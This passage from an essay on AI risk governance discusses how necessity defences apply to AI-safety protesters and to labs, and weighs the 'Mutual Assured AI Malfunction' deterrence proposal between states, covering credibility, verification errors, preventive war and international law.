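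These strict rulings also weaken a lab's claim of necessity. If months of planning undermine an activist's claim of emergency, they should also undermine the same claim by a company that plans its training runs months ahead. A lab should also have to try lawful alternatives before exposing everyone to a risk of catastrophe, if a protester has to try them before blocking a door.

Protests have continued since Kaufmyn's conviction. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August. But Pho (2026) sees a gap, in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. A person can think a catastrophe likely and also think that drastic measures would do nothing to prevent it, so this gap doesn't show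 that the advocates disbelieve their own warnings.

### Threats between states

No court or legislature has authority over both the United States and China, so each might try to stop the other's project by threatening it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a version of this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, escalating if milder measures failed. Since every state would expect this, none would try. They thought something like this already held, and that states could make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke them and by building data centres far from cities.

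Whether such a threat works depends on how likely a racing state thinks it is that a rival will stop it. Suppose its leaders value winning at 100, being sabotaged at minus 50 and staying out of the race at zero. They will race unless they think the chance of being stopped is above about 67%. Now suppose they suspect that the rival is racing in secret, so they value staying out at minus 40. The threat then deters them only if they think the chance is above about 93%. A threat therefore has to be more reliable when states distrust each other.

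Reliability requires each side to see what the other is doing. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that this is much harder with AI than the proposal assumes. A state could miss a dangerous project, or mistake an ordinary one for a bid for dominance and attack it. Even if the chance of such a mistake were only 1% a month, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one within three years. Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect because it threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, while this proposal requires a state to act on its interpretation of what a rival is building.

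Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race and consider it especially plausible if states can't credibly promise not to use AI to dominate one another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on the same fear to keep the peace. Both could be right, since a threat that usually restrains a rival may still lead to war when it fails. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still suggest that carefully designed deterrence measures, alongside cooperation, might be a better option than racing.

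A state that makes such threats also lacks the authority it has at home. It can't claim to decide on behalf of another country's citizens, who can't vote in its elections or appeal to its courts. The United Nations Charter generally forbids states to threaten or use force, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Some sabotage may not legally count as force, but the target might still treat it as an attack.

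The threat would be easier to defend if it enforced a limit that both states had accepted and could check. Each state would then know what it had to avoid and would not have to guess the other's intentions. A state that threatens its rival's project while continuing its own is demanding a monopoly, which gives the rival a strong reason to hurry.
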